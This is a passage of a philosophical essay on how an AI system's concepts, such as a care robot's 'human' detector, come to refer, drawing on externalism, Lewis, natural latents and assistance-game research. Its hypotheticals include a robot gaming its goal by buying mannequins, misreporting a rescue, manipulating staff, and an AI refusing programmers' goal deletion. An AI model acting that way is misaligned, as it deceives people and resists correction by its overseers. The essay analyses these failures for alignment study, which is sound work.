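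This shows that a model's weights do not determine what its words mean, which externalists already accept. They can say that the model trained on English* uses words with English* meanings, just as Oscar and Twin Oscar mean different things by "water" even though they match on the inside.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, questions whether a word's history can fix its reference even for people. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because only H₂O figures in the word's history on Earth. But it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every glass of water that anyone ever pointed at also contained oxygen. A good explanation has to cite something that is true of H₂O and not of oxygen, and the bare history doesn't include anything like that.

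Bringing in experts does not obviously help, because whenever chemists are near water they are near oxygen too. Chemists also use "water" when they ask for a drink, and how pure a sample has to be depends on the experiment, so one can't reply that they use the word only for pure samples.

This is a version of the qua problem, so it affects "human" as well. Ostertag seems right that history alone is not enough, but it is less clear that this stops language models' words from referring. If English speakers' intentions settled long ago that "water" means the liquid and not one of its ingredients, a newcomer might inherit that meaning without having to settle it again, just as Luke inherits the name "Peano" without having met Peano. Ostertag can reply that, for Kripke, passing a name on requires an intention too. He accepts that nothing would stop a model's words from referring if models could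 have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he calls this a big "if".

The dispute is over whether training can replace an intention to use words as other speakers do. Koch's case that it can is fairly strong for a common word with a settled use, because the intention was meant to keep usage continuous, and training does that more strictly than most people's intentions do.

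### Words without samples and names without a history

Even if this is right for "Peano" and "tiger", it may not be right for a whole vocabulary. In a 2024 reply, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accepted Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions but objected to generalising it. A word such as "democracy" has no external anchor, because its history doesn't lead back to an object that somebody once named.

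Koch answers this sort of worry by drawing on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that the social world, like the natural world, contains objective types. People can point to some coins and notes and mean by "money" whatever type of thing these are. This works less well for "democracy", since people who disagree about what democracy is will also disagree about which countries to point at.

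Another answer is internalism about meaning, which says that a word gets its meaning from the role its associated concept plays in a person's thinking. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Anders Søgaard defends a strong version for language models because he observes that a model's vectors form nearly the same shape as the vectors for other languages, and as perceptual and physical spaces. They object that a structure never determines what it is the structure of. The table that defines "and" in logic also describes an electrical component whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, but that component is not thinking about conjunction.

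Designers would also like to use "harm", "fair" and "good" in an AI's goals, and the lack of samples is a problem for these words, though not for "human".

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald considered the idea that language models, like libraries or photocopiers, pass on the meaning that human authors put in. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. A language model, however, usually produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argued that these sentences can still derive their meaning from human text, since training makes a model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The English* example is a better objection to this proposal than to externalism in general, because it suggests that the model is sensitive only to patterns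 that accompany intelligibility.

Lederman and Mahowald then raised a problem about new names. Suppose a resident of the care home describes a stray cat, and the robot's language model suggests calling it Mothball. No training text used "Mothball" for that cat, so the name can't inherit its reference from earlier use. They pointed out that the case would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, it would have them, because a system has such attitudes if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

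If the resident starts using the name, the explanation is simpler, because she can then do the naming herself. That explanation does not cover names that a model uses only in its own notes. For example, a robot planning an evacuation might invent the label "group B" for the people it will fetch last. Nobody else has used the label for them, so its reference would have to come from the robot's own states and what it does with those states.

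### A classifier that calls people "high risk"

The care robot's detector has learned no English, so arguments about inherited words do not apply to it directly. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a system much more like it. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit classifies Lucie, a mortgage applicant, as high risk, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes the output an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, which does not answer her question.

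Cappelen and Dever think the bank is looking in the wrong place. A coin's molecules reveal little about why it is valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. Cappelen and Dever hold that content likewise depends on relations to the surroundings, for AI systems as much as for people.

But SmartCredit does not meet the conditions that externalists usually state. It has never pointed at a risky borrower and named the property, and it has no intention to use "high risk" as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever reply that philosophers built these conditions by studying only humans. Humans point with their fingers and pick up names by ear, but these are accidents of how we refer. If aliens with quite different bodies could talk about the world, a theory of reference should allow for them. Cappelen and Dever therefore start from the human pattern and remove what is peculiar to humans,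 while keeping enough detail to avoid a theory as vague as "some relation to the environment". Mandelkern and Linzen see less need for this revision, since they think ordinary externalism may fit language models as it stands.

In Cappelen and Dever's proposal, training SmartCredit on past cases that people have labelled "high risk" or "low risk" takes the place of Kripke's baptism. This training anchors the output to the property of being high risk, because the scoring function rewards agreement with labels for that property. They call this a schematic starting point and mostly discuss what it leaves open.

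One difficulty is mislabelling. A programmer called Pat goes through the bank's records and labels borrowers who defaulted "high risk". Among thousands of cases, she mistakenly gives that label to three people who repaid their loans. One version of the theory anchors the output to whatever property the cases with the same label actually share. That property cannot be high risk, because three of the borrowers lack it. Another version anchors the output to the property Pat intended to mark, so the output still refers to high risk despite her mistakes.

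If all the cases labelled "human" must share the property, a single mislabelled waxwork rules out H, living humans, as what the care robot's detector is about. If the labellers' intention counts instead, the detector's state is about H no matter how many waxworks they mislabel.

The scoring function also matters, because training with the logarithmic loss discourages extreme errors more strongly than training with the Brier score, which squares the error. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk borrower a probability of only 0.01 of being high risk. If that probability drops to 0.001, the Brier score rises from 0.980 to 0.998, an increase of less than 2 per cent. The logarithmic loss, which is used for the care robot's detector, rises from 4.61 to 6.91, an increase of 50 per cent.

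Cappelen and Dever imagine that bitcoin speculators are especially hard to assess. The output might then mean "high risk" under a theory based on the Brier score, but "bitcoin speculator or high risk" under one based on the logarithmic loss. The example depends on the network being unable to assess these people accurately. Both scores are best on average when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so a network with enough data and capacity should learn to give the same probabilities with either score.

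To choose between such theories, they adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Alex believes that he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and concludes that she has three qualities that she actually lacks. A woman in New Zealand happens to have all three. An interpreter who wanted as many of Alex's beliefs as possible to be true would say that his word "she" refers to the woman in New Zealand. It obviously refers to Bea, and Williamson's explanation is that a good interpretation maximises knowledge. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him, but he knows nothing about the other woman.

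Cappelen and Dever instead favour the interpretation that maximises the interpreter's knowledge, because people attribute content to AI systems to learn from them. The meaning of SmartCredit's output then depends partly on its users. If many bitcoin speculators apply, the bank may learn more by reading the output as "bitcoin speculator or high risk". If hardly any do, "high risk" is more informative.

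This is a sensible way for a bank to decide how to read a score. It also fits the care robot when a nurse reads "human in corridor" on a screen, since she learns most if the phrase means H. It seems less suitable when the detector's output goes straight to the robot's planner and nobody reads it. The designers then want to know what the robot will seek out and protect, and the most informative interpretation may not show them that.

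### Copies, experts and stop signs

Cappelen and Dever ask when a trained network still refers to the same things after a company copies it, modifies it or lets it go on learning. A network trained in Oslo to recognise ducks presumably still refers to ducks when someone emails a copy to Austin. The answer is less clear if engineers take a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and, using only a description of eiders, adjust its weights so that it responds to eiders instead.

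Cappelen and Dever's hardest case is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer and correct some of its original labels. Its categories might reveal that "cancer" lumps together conditions that medicine should separate. Or they might drift to a set of blood measurements that interests nobody. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such cases have no answer yet, and that speech communities will have to decide how to treat them.

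They also suggest that AI systems could join the experts other people defer to. A detector that regularly outperformed oncologists might help to settle what "cancer" applies to. This kind of deference would be dangerous for "human". If the staff of a care home came to defer to the robots about who is human, they could lose the standard they now use to identify the robots' errors.

Cappelen and Dever argue that engineers can't avoid all this by treating a detector's output simply as evidence. Their example is a detector trained on photographs of stop signs. Treating its output as evidence, they say, assumes that it reliably detects stop signs. We know only that it responds to some complicated property of images, which they call S, and that S was correlated with stop signs in the training set. A few strips of coloured tape on a stop sign can be enough to make images of it lack S.

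That is a fair reply, but it limits what their theory can offer. Labels for stop signs may make the output refer to stop signs, so that the machine is wrong about the sign with tape on it, but a car that relies on the machine will still drive past that sign.

Using the designers' purpose instead to settle what a system's states refer to would leave open what those states respond to. Cappelen and Dever, in another context, describe a bank that asks an adviser to work out which loans would improve its finances. His choices turn out well, and the bank asks what he looks for in an application. If he answers that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, his employers will feel that he is keeping something back. Their aim explains why he has his rule, but they want to know what the rule is. Similarly, the designers' wish to protect humans explains why the detector has the state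 it has, but not what the state responds to.

### Goals written in English

Suppose the company gives the care robot a language model and the written instruction "Keep the humans in this building safe." This has an advantage over a goal defined by the detector, because the sentence already means the right thing. The engineers wrote it with every intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye could require, and their objection concerns what models produce, so it does not apply here. The English word "human" also does not mean "thing that labellers would tag as human", so T is not a correct reading of the instruction.

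But the robot may still use the old detector when it acts on the sentence. If a home with 40 residents caught fire, the robot might carry out 39 of them and a mannequin, then send the message "All 40 humans are out." The message is false if the robot's word "humans" has inherited its reference from English, but true if the word means whatever sets off the detector. Reference through the community therefore allows the fire brigade to say that the robot got it wrong, but it doesn't help the robot notice that a resident is still inside.

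English determines what the instruction means. Mandelkern and Linzen and their critics disagree about what the words in the robot's messages and plans refer to. Neither the instruction's meaning nor the reference of the robot's words determines what the states that guide its rescue represent, and whom it carries out depends on those states.

Burge's patient stops treating his thigh for arthritis once the doctor corrects him. A robot whose language and actions were connected in this way would put the mannequin down when told what it was carrying, and go back for the last resident. Designers can build and test for this connection, which is more useful to them than the history of the word alone. The robot would also have to treat correction as the patient does. He takes the doctor's statement as good evidence about arthritis, but does not think that saying it makes it true. A robot that counted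 as human whatever people called human could meet its goal by getting the staff to call the mannequin a resident.

Developers already describe what they want from AI systems in ordinary language. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should think and behave. The company says there that, unless it specifies otherwise, it uses words such as "good", "wise", "virtuous" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean, with whatever status the true theory of ethics gives them. It adds that this is simplest if everyday ethical talk refers to something determinate that is the same for all speakers, but accepts that the truth may be more complicated.

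This is deference of the kind that Putnam and Burge described. Just as an English speaker in 1750 could ask for water without knowing what water was, Anthropic hopes to ask for ethical behaviour without first having a theory of ethics. This has advantages over giving a definition, because the definition's words would also need interpreting and any mistake in it would become part of the goal. If Anthropic appeals to common usage instead, it can ask for the right thing even if it is wrong about what is ethical.

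Deferring to a language community can succeed only if common usage gives the word a definite referent. Putnam could defer to botanists about elms, but no group has comparable authority over "good", and communities may not all use the word for the same thing. Even where usage settles the meaning, a model trained on the document might learn to aim at something that usually accompanies ethical behaviour, such as approval from the people who read its answers.

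## The case that the world supplies categories any mind would find

Deferring to a community works only if something has already settled what the community's words refer to. Usage alone may not do this, because many categories can fit the same usage. In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) proposed that the world settles much of the rest, because some categories are better candidates for reference than others, whatever speakers say or intend. He was responding to an argument by Putnam that seemed to show that words could refer to almost anything.

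The argument concerns what Lewis calls global descriptivism. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because the words in that description already have meanings. Global descriptivism treats every word this way at once, so any interpretation of a language is correct if it makes the speakers' whole theory of the world true.

Such interpretations are far too easy to find. Suppose a care home contains two residents, Ada and Ben, and two mannequins that the staff call Max and Mo. The staff believe only that Ada and Ben are human and breathe, and that Max and Mo are not human and don't breathe. A perverse interpreter could take "Ada" and "Ben" to name the mannequins, "Max" and "Mo" to name the residents, and "human" and "breathes" to apply only to the mannequins. Everything the staff believe would still be true. Adding more beliefs wouldn't rule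 out such an interpretation, because the interpreter could make the same swap in every new word.

One reply is that something further, such as causation, ties words to things. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. The staff would only be adding the sentence "'human' refers to whatever causes us to say 'human'", and the interpreter could reinterpret "causes" as well. Lewis thought this answer confused two requirements. A causal theory requires the word actually to stand in the causal relation, not just that a sentence about causes come out true on some interpretation. The perverse interpretation fails the first requirement even if nobody in the home has ever thought about reference.

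Lewis instead preferred a constraint on the referents themselves, which he took from G. H. Merrill. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to the fundamental ones. The chain is long for cats and pencils, but far longer for most random collections of things. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, with green things lower and "grue" things lower still. Grue is a colour invented by Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then.

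The correct interpretation of speakers' words best balances naturalness with making their beliefs true. This is why people had words for cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks, and why they can still talk about grue things once they have defined "grue".

For the care robot, naturalness rules out needlessly complicated rivals to "human", such as "human aged 105 or under", but closer rivals are harder to exclude. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" near a rabbit and cannot tell whether the word means rabbits or brief stages in rabbits' lives. Lewis admitted in a footnote that rabbit-stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits to be the word's meaning, if at all, and accepted that some indeterminacy would remain.

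Chalmers objects to Lewis's appeal to naturalness for much the same reason he objects to purely causal theories. If naturalness could overrule speakers' considered judgements, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. The cases that support Lewis are ones like "gold", which refers only to the element and not also to fool's gold, but speakers who know the facts already judge that they meant the element. Chalmers leaves naturalness a limited independent role where people's dispositions are incomplete or irrational, as when someone who means "plus" adds badly.

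A bare detector has no considered judgements, so naturalness would have to fix its reference entirely from outside. The evidence for that version of the theory is thin, because it consists of speakers' judgements. Williams (2007) also describes conditions under which eligibility picks the wrong referents, and Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, reports that Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the usual reading gets Lewis wrong.

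### Natural abstractions

Lewis left it to physics to discover the most natural properties. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asks instead which summaries of the world help with prediction. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth generalised from such cases in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post that introduced a research project. The hypothesis has three parts:

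- The information about one part of the world that matters far away fits into a short summary.
- These summaries are the objects and categories that people ordinarily think and talk about.
- A wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same ones.

In a set of slides, Wentworth limits the second part of the hypothesis to "most human concepts". If the hypothesis holds for "human", an AI that models the world well will form the category without labels, and the designers will only have to point to it.

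The main argument comes from how children learn words. A child can learn "dog" from one to five examples, although the number of possible categories is astronomically large. Nearly all the learning must therefore happen before anyone says the word, as the child notices patterns that other people notice too. This is good evidence that humans share a small stock of candidate categories, but weaker evidence about other minds, because humans also share a type of brain.

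One commenter accepted that some abstractions are useful but doubted that they are unique, since even people divide up the world differently. Another gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by tracking an imagined third island against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge. Wentworth answered that needs and surroundings affect which abstractions a mind uses, but not which are available. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but nobody has a concept that is almost but not quite snow. If so, a rough indication is enough to pick out the right concept.

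The care robot's designers would like H, the category of living humans, to be one that any mind would find. A million slightly faulty labels would be enough to pick out H if no other category fit them about as well, but L, the category of things that look human, does. Membership in H supports very different predictions from membership in L, yet the labels barely separate the two.

Wentworth does not think pointing to the right category would make an AI safe. In the comments, he imagines an AI with a precise specification of "strawberry on a plate". It would produce a real strawberry, but it might take over the world in the process.

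### When one mind's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove theorems about part of this picture. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden, or "latent", variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he happens to use. The answer depends on two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

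- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either observable alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. You can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one chunk by observing those in a distant chunk.

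Suppose a bedroom in the care home is either occupied or empty, its lamp is on or off, its radio is on or off, and none of these three facts affects the others. A camera records occupancy and the lamp, and a microphone records occupancy and the radio. Occupancy is a natural latent here because you can learn it from either record, and once you know it, knowing whether the lamp is on doesn't help you predict whether the radio is. Bob might use a more detailed variable, "occupancy and lamp", which also satisfies mediation, and Alice can work out occupancy from it. If she had used the detailed variable and Bob had used occupancy alone, she could not have worked out the state of the lamp from his.

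In general, if both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. Being natural is sufficient because Bob's variable makes the two records independent, so it must contain any information that can be recovered from each record alone. It is also necessary because Bob could use the entire camera record or the entire microphone record as his variable. Each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from either record alone.

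The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

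The theorems do not show that a given concept is a natural latent, or that training will find it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a 2024 post by the same pair, gives an informal reason to expect different minds to converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary of one part of a system that keeps everything relevant to the other parts, so minds with limited memory should tend to use it. But some systems have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a biased coin have none, because one flip is not enough to determine the bias.

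"Dog" looks like a good candidate, since you can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome. "Human" should do equally well if few other things look human. Suppose that 500,000 of the care robot's million images show people, 200 show mannequins that look exactly like people, and the rest obviously don't show a living human. An image then leaves, on average, only about 0.0025 bits of uncertainty about whether it shows a living human. Now suppose a planner buys mannequins until they make up half of the human-looking figures in the home. An image of such a figure still shows that it is human-shaped, but it tells you nothing about whether the figure is alive, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty.

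*Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar point about vehicles. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, but manufacturers could change the clusters by building enough new kinds of vehicle. A planner whose goal depends on pictures has a reason to change the category of humans in this way, though few people do.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and how to divide them up. A more capable AI may predict things that people cannot, and the guarantee covers only predictions the AI and people share.

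### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite experiments on neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network turns each input into a vector. To compare two networks, researchers give them matching items, such as pictures and their captions, and check whether the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly. Larger networks were more alike by this measure.

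*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from the way researchers measured it. Global measures, which compare the whole arrangement at once, give even unrelated networks a positive score, and that score rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of matching by luck.

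To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one network's items, so that a picture of a dog might line up with a caption about a boat, and recalculated the score each time. They then counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are nearest neighbours, though not about how near they are. Chance has little effect on the measure of shared neighbours. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours for each, unrelated networks share 1 per cent of their neighbours on average, whatever their size.

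*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It reported that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612, and that much of the similarity therefore comes from shared design and is reduced by training. But the score is one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues distrust, so the result may count more against the measure than against convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that global and neighbour measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

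*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges there is no consensus about what networks converge to. Much of the disagreement is about how strong a claim to test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the original hypothesis claims one of the strictest kinds of agreement, but the evidence for it is shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds.

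Shared neighbours do not show where a category ends. Two networks could both place a waxwork nearest to photographs of people, yet only one might classify it as human. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to Fodor's disjunction problem and argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, probably one that considers how a system uses the representation in a task.

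### How people and vision models sort pictures

Agreement among networks would help the designers only if the networks also agreed with people. Google DeepMind tested this in a study that *Nature* published in November 2025. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes the task, in which people and vision models look at three pictures and choose the odd one out. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both choose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most of the models choose the cat because the models give more weight to background colour and texture.

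*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, gives results for three kinds of judgement. A model's score is the share of judgements on which it agrees with the majority of people, and guessing would score 33 per cent.

| Judgement | Models before extra training | Models after | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
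| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At class boundaries | 82–94% for classifiers and image–text models | Up to 93% | 89% |

A model can beat the human benchmark because individual people often disagree with the majority.

Many of the models were already good at telling classes apart, which is the skill the care robot's test measures, but they were much worse at larger groupings. One model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. So a model can sort pictures into the right classes while organising those classes quite differently from people.

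To improve the models, the team adapted one large vision model to a collection of human odd-one-out judgements. That model then judged millions of new triplets drawn from a million images, and the team used its answers to retrain the others. The retrained models placed lizards closer to the other animals. They also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from a single example, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

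These results give the natural abstraction hypothesis mixed support. The models did not find the human arrangement on their own, and their arrangements became much more similar to one another only after they had learned from human judgements. But adopting the human arrangement helped them with tasks unrelated to imitating people's similarity judgements, which suggests that it captures something real. Wentworth could also object that training on still pictures is too limited. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also learned from text, and it performed about as well as the better vision models, or slightly above them, but well below the retrained ones.

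### Categories that people cannot express

An AI that did not converge on human categories might have categories that no human language can express. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic logs, and finds a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might cut across "disease", "violence" and all our other categories. An AI that could redesign its own maps might even represent places without anything like names or predicates.

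Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks this conflates three possibilities: strange predicates like "grue", expressions of an unfamiliar logical type, and content that is neither true nor false. He does not count grue-like predicates as truly alien, because they are still predicates. He believes the other two are possible, but complains that Cappelen and Dever never ask whether they are. For the care robot, a grue-like category is enough to cause a problem. "Human, or mannequin at dusk" is such a category, and Lewis's theory would allow the robot's state to refer to it if it fitted the robot's use much better than "human" did.

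In discussing existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, Cappelen and Dever argue that we must settle whether an AI's content is alien before we can even think about aligning it. Designers might want every AI to obey Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. An AI can follow exactly that law only if it shares our concepts of injury and harm.

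They do not think alien content would force us to give up the law. We could look for a concept in the AI whose content depends on facts about human flourishing, or one that does the same job for the AI as "harm" does for us. They call this matching "bridging". They use "integration" for another option, in which people learn to use the AI's concept themselves.

Bridging seems more promising for conversation than for goals. Two people can discuss Europe with slightly different borders in mind, but a planner may seek out the cases where two concepts differ, as the robot did when it bought mannequins. The claim that we must settle the question of content first also seems too strong. A company can limit how much its robot may spend without knowing what any of the robot's states mean.

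In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) also argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a short one will still think the tall glass has more juice, so the child and an adult may disagree about what a fair share is even if both want fair shares. Rane and colleagues attribute a pedestrian's death in a collision with a self-driving Uber to the car's lack of any concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, a fault that better values would not have corrected.

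Cappelen and Dever's order, with concepts first and values later, is right for the care robot, which can't protect humans if it mistakes them for bedding. It is less clearly right for concepts that already involve values. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that American landowners once owned the air above their land without limit, until aeroplanes made this inconvenient and the law changed. The commenter took this to show that what people value affects their concepts, but Wentworth thought it showed only that people had defined an existing concept badly. Either way, Cappelen and Dever could not leave values until later when searching for an alien concept of harm, because they would have to begin with some view of what makes a human life go well.

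### Species, person or body

"Human" could pick out at least three fairly natural categories: the species *Homo sapiens*; the person, in the philosophical sense of a being that can reason and think of itself as lasting through time; and the human-shaped body, which is close to L. A waxwork, or a visitor from the imaginary planet of human lookalikes with a different biology, would fit some of these categories but not others.

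| Category | Typical resident | Waxwork | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Yes | No | No |
| Person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human-shaped body | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The species probably does best on Wentworth's test. A face, a voice or a drop of blood is usually enough to identify a member, and membership predicts thousands of other things, from body temperature to the effects of a drug. The designers would still have to add "living", since a blood sample is also biologically human. Personhood predicts what someone will say and plan, but a drop of blood does not reveal it, and people's idea of a person may depend on their moral instincts. The body is the most natural of the three categories for a system that receives only pictures, because every view of it shows the same shape.

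Lewis's test is harder to apply, because nobody has worked out how long a definition of any of these would be in the language of physics. Biological kinds presumably do fairly well. English speakers also accept that a waxwork is not human, however lifelike it looks, so both fit with usage and naturalness favour the species as the meaning of the English word "human".

As interpretations of the detector's state, H and L fit the test results almost equally well. If living members of the species form the more natural class, Lewis's balance of fit and naturalness therefore favours H. It does so without relying on what the labellers intended, which the labels and the training could not do. But H and L are nearly tied only if we count just the test images. Once the robot has bought 100,000 mannequins and classified them all as human, L fits its use far better, and H's naturalness would have to outweigh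 a great many apparent mistakes.

The most natural category may also not be the one the designers want. If the visitor from the other planet moved into the care home, the staff would presumably want the robot to carry her out of a fire, but a robot whose goal was about the human species would leave her there.

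## The case for goals that point to whatever the designers meant

If the robot left the visitor in the fire, its designers would want to change its goal. A robot that was certain of its goal would have a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explains why with an example of an AI that has three goals and programmers who want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self would not pursue the third goal after the deletion. It currently wants that goal achieved, so it refuses.

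An AI has no such reason to protect something it does only as a means. If the care robot checks a room every hour because the resident tends to fall, it will stop when it learns that she has moved out. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its highest goals in the same way. In his design, which he called external reference semantics, the AI's description of its goal is a set of hypotheses about something outside the AI, and what the programmers say is evidence about that thing. The AI can therefore start with a poor description of humans and still have a goal about humans.

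He contrasted this with two simpler designs. In the care robot's case, the three goals would be:

- **Protect whatever the entry "human" in my memory describes.** The robot can achieve this by rewriting the entry.
- **Protect things that fit this description.** Rewriting the entry no longer helps, but the robot will resist its designers' corrections too.
- **Protect humans, whom this description probably fits.** The robot has a reason to accept corrections, because a better description helps it to protect the right things. It gains nothing by rewriting the entry, because that would not change who is human.

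Yudkowsky's worked example shows how much a programmer's feedback could change an AI's confidence. The AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is "friendly", meaning roughly good for people. It expects the programmers to approve a friendly action 80 per cent of the time, object to it 0.01 per cent of the time, and otherwise say nothing. It expects them to object to an unfriendly action 90 per cent of the time, approve it 1 per cent of the time, and say nothing 9 per cent of the time. If they approve, the AI's confidence that the action is friendly rises to 99.86 per cent. If they object, it becomes 99.90 per cent sure that the action is unfriendly. Even silence raises its confidence that the action is friendly to 95.24 per cent, because the programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad. That last figure holds only if somebody is watching, so a robot working alone at night should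 learn nothing from silence.

### When asking beats acting

Suppose the care robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its goal is about H, living human beings, and a 40 per cent chance that it is about L, things that look human. A fire breaks out, and the robot has time to clear only one of two rooms. A resident lies hidden under blankets in the bedroom, and three mannequins are in the sewing room. The robot knows what is in each room, but not whether its designers want it to save the resident or the mannequins. It can call a designer, who gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time.

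| Plan | Successes if the goal is about H | Successes if the goal is about L | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the bedroom | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Clear the sewing room | 0 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.98 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

If the robot can't ask, it will save the mannequins, even though it thinks H is more likely. If it asks and the designer says "living people", the probability of H becomes

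0.6 × 0.98 / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02) ≈ 0.987,

and the robot goes to the bedroom. Asking takes time, but it is still the better plan as long as the delay reduces the chance of a successful rescue by less than 32 per cent. A second call would add only about 0.02 expected successes, so it would be worth making only if the delay cost less than about 2 per cent. And if both hypotheses favoured the same room, the robot would have no reason to call at all.

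Yudkowsky points out that an AI can see the value of asking before it has any idea what the answer will be. In one of his dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should probably turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It checks first, because a ten-second delay does far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake.

One weakness of the calculation is that it values a mannequin saved under L as much as a person saved under H. The robot's evidence doesn't determine their relative value, so the designers have to choose it. The choice matters most when one hypothesis makes success very cheap. In the earlier example, $50,000 could buy either a year's care for one person or 500 mannequins. After the designer's answer, the robot still gives L a probability of 1.3 per cent, so it expects 500 mannequins to count as 6.7 successes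 and the person as one. It would still buy the mannequins. A second answer to the same effect would reduce their expected value to 0.14, but only if the two designers' errors are independent. An uncertain robot may therefore need much stronger evidence when deciding how to spend money than when deciding whether to enter a bedroom.

The robot must also have the right hypothesis on its list. If the designers would want it to save the alien visitor, neither H nor L is correct, and the designers' answers about mannequins will only make the robot more confident in H. As it nears certainty, it has less and less reason to ask them further questions.

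### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical game, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, not the human's feedback or the robot's own estimate, so the robot does better if it finds out what θ is.

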